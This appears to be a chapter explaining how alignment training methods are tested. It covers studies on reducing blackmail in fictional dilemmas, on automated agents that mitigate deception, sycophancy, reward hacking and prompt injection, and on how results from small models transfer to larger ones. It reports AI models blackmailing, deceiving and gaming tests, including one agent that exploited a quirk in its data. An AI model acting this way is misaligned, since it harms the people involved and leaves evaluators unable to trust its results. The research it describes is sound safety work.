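A model trained on examples that resemble a test may learn to pass that test and little else. Anthropic was able to measure this effect when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas that resembled the test, with answers in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this training text it fell to about 1 percent.

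Training on dilemmas that resembled the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in the company's separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They then tried training data that looked quite different from the test: conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but never has to act itself. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour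 on the test was 19 percent.

The comparison works because the researchers had reason to expect a difference between the two measures. A method that changed the model's general behaviour should improve both, while a method that taught it to recognise one kind of scenario should improve only its results on the test. Test results alone could not have shown which had happened.

An audit covers only the situations its designers thought of, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out others in which the model would do harm. An audit also becomes less independent each time researchers use it to choose between methods, since they may pick one that happens to suit it. And the company that trained the model designed the audit, so outsiders would learn more from a different audit run by someone else.

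### Ten failures at once

A wider set of tests makes it harder for a method to succeed by suiting just one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways of training small models to avoid each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. An agent could try a method in about half an hour on a single chip, see its score and then try another. A search like this is very good at finding methods that suit the test, so it is likely to exploit any weakness in the test.

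Like the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training, the score measured how much of a gap a method closed, but here the gap ran from the untrained model to perfect behaviour. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so it was zero if a method did nothing on one test.

To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents only a single test of prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions that the model should ignore. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of prompt injection, it closed 2.0 percent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 percent. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the problem was mostly solved. The researchers repeated the experiment with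 attempts to trick models into giving harmful help. Three teams each improved on a different test, but their best methods made almost no difference on average on tests the teams had not seen.

The agents did much better when they had to satisfy several tests. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method improved results on a further test that the agents never saw. The researchers used that test to help pick methods, and the methods they picked also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of their automated audits, in which another AI system holds open-ended conversations with the model and tries to make it misbehave.

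Higher scores did not always mean safer models, though. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, using a scale on which lower is safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so almost all the benefit came from reaching the middle. They audited only four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour, so they treat this as an open question. The pattern resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, although here the audit result levelled off and did not clearly get worse.

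The battery can only measure failures that somebody has already described and built a test for. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this more clearly when they dropped "reliably" from their original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and limited the claim to well-characterized failures. The agents' best score for each kind of misbehaviour was also the highest of about 150, so luck has inflated it somewhat.

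### What small open models can show

The models in this battery had about two to seven billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Using small models makes it possible to try 1,601 methods, and anyone can repeat the work because the developers have published the models. Small models are well suited to ruling out methods. If a method works on one test but fails on related tests in a small model, it has a problem that researchers should fix before spending more money on it.

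Evidence that such methods carry over to larger models is mixed. Chen and colleagues applied their chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents working on weak-to-strong training with two small open models found a method that recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. The same method recovered 94 percent on mathematics but only 47 percent on coding. When Anthropic took the larger step of trying the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

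That result comes from one method, scored in a simple way, so it doesn't show that small models are useless as guides. Anthropic suspects that the agents exploited peculiarities of the models and data they used. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot.

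A search can also work directly on a large model, which avoids the need to extrapolate from a smaller one. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the agent had been optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the experiment lacks the separate check that proved revealing in the work by Kutasov and colleagues.

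Some problems will not appear in small models. For example, if a model cannot plan over several days, researchers cannot use it to study what goes wrong in plans of that length. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now do routinely. A good result on a small model is a reason to run the larger experiment, but it is a poor substitute for that experiment.

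### A checklist for the backflip

These designs suggest questions that a reader can ask about any showcase task. The backflip does well on some of them.

| Question | Answer for the backflip |
|---|---|
| Does the task contain what makes the harder work difficult? | It contained the cost of human time and the lack of a ready-made score. It left out work that people misjudge. |
| Would readers have heard about a failure? | Probably for the Atari games, where the researchers reported several. Nobody has published how many new behaviours they tried. |
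| Did the researchers compare the method with a simpler one? | Yes, with a reward that took two hours to write, but they judged the two flips themselves. |
| Could anyone have caught the judge making a mistake? | Yes, by watching the video, but mistakes were unlikely. |
| Did the researchers vary the gap between the judge and the system? | No. |
| Did they test the result on something the training had not targeted? | Not for the backflip. McKinney and colleagues later found that reward models for another robot could fail when they trained new agents. |

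In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could have tested what happens when a judge cannot see something that counts. With the same robots and budget, they could have run a second version of their experiment that kept the invisible force penalty for grading and told the people comparing clips to prefer gentle movement. Because the simulator records every force exactly, they would have known how often people approved of a robot that was straining its joints. They could then have collected more comparisons, or trained the robot for longer, to see whether the hidden strain got better or worse.
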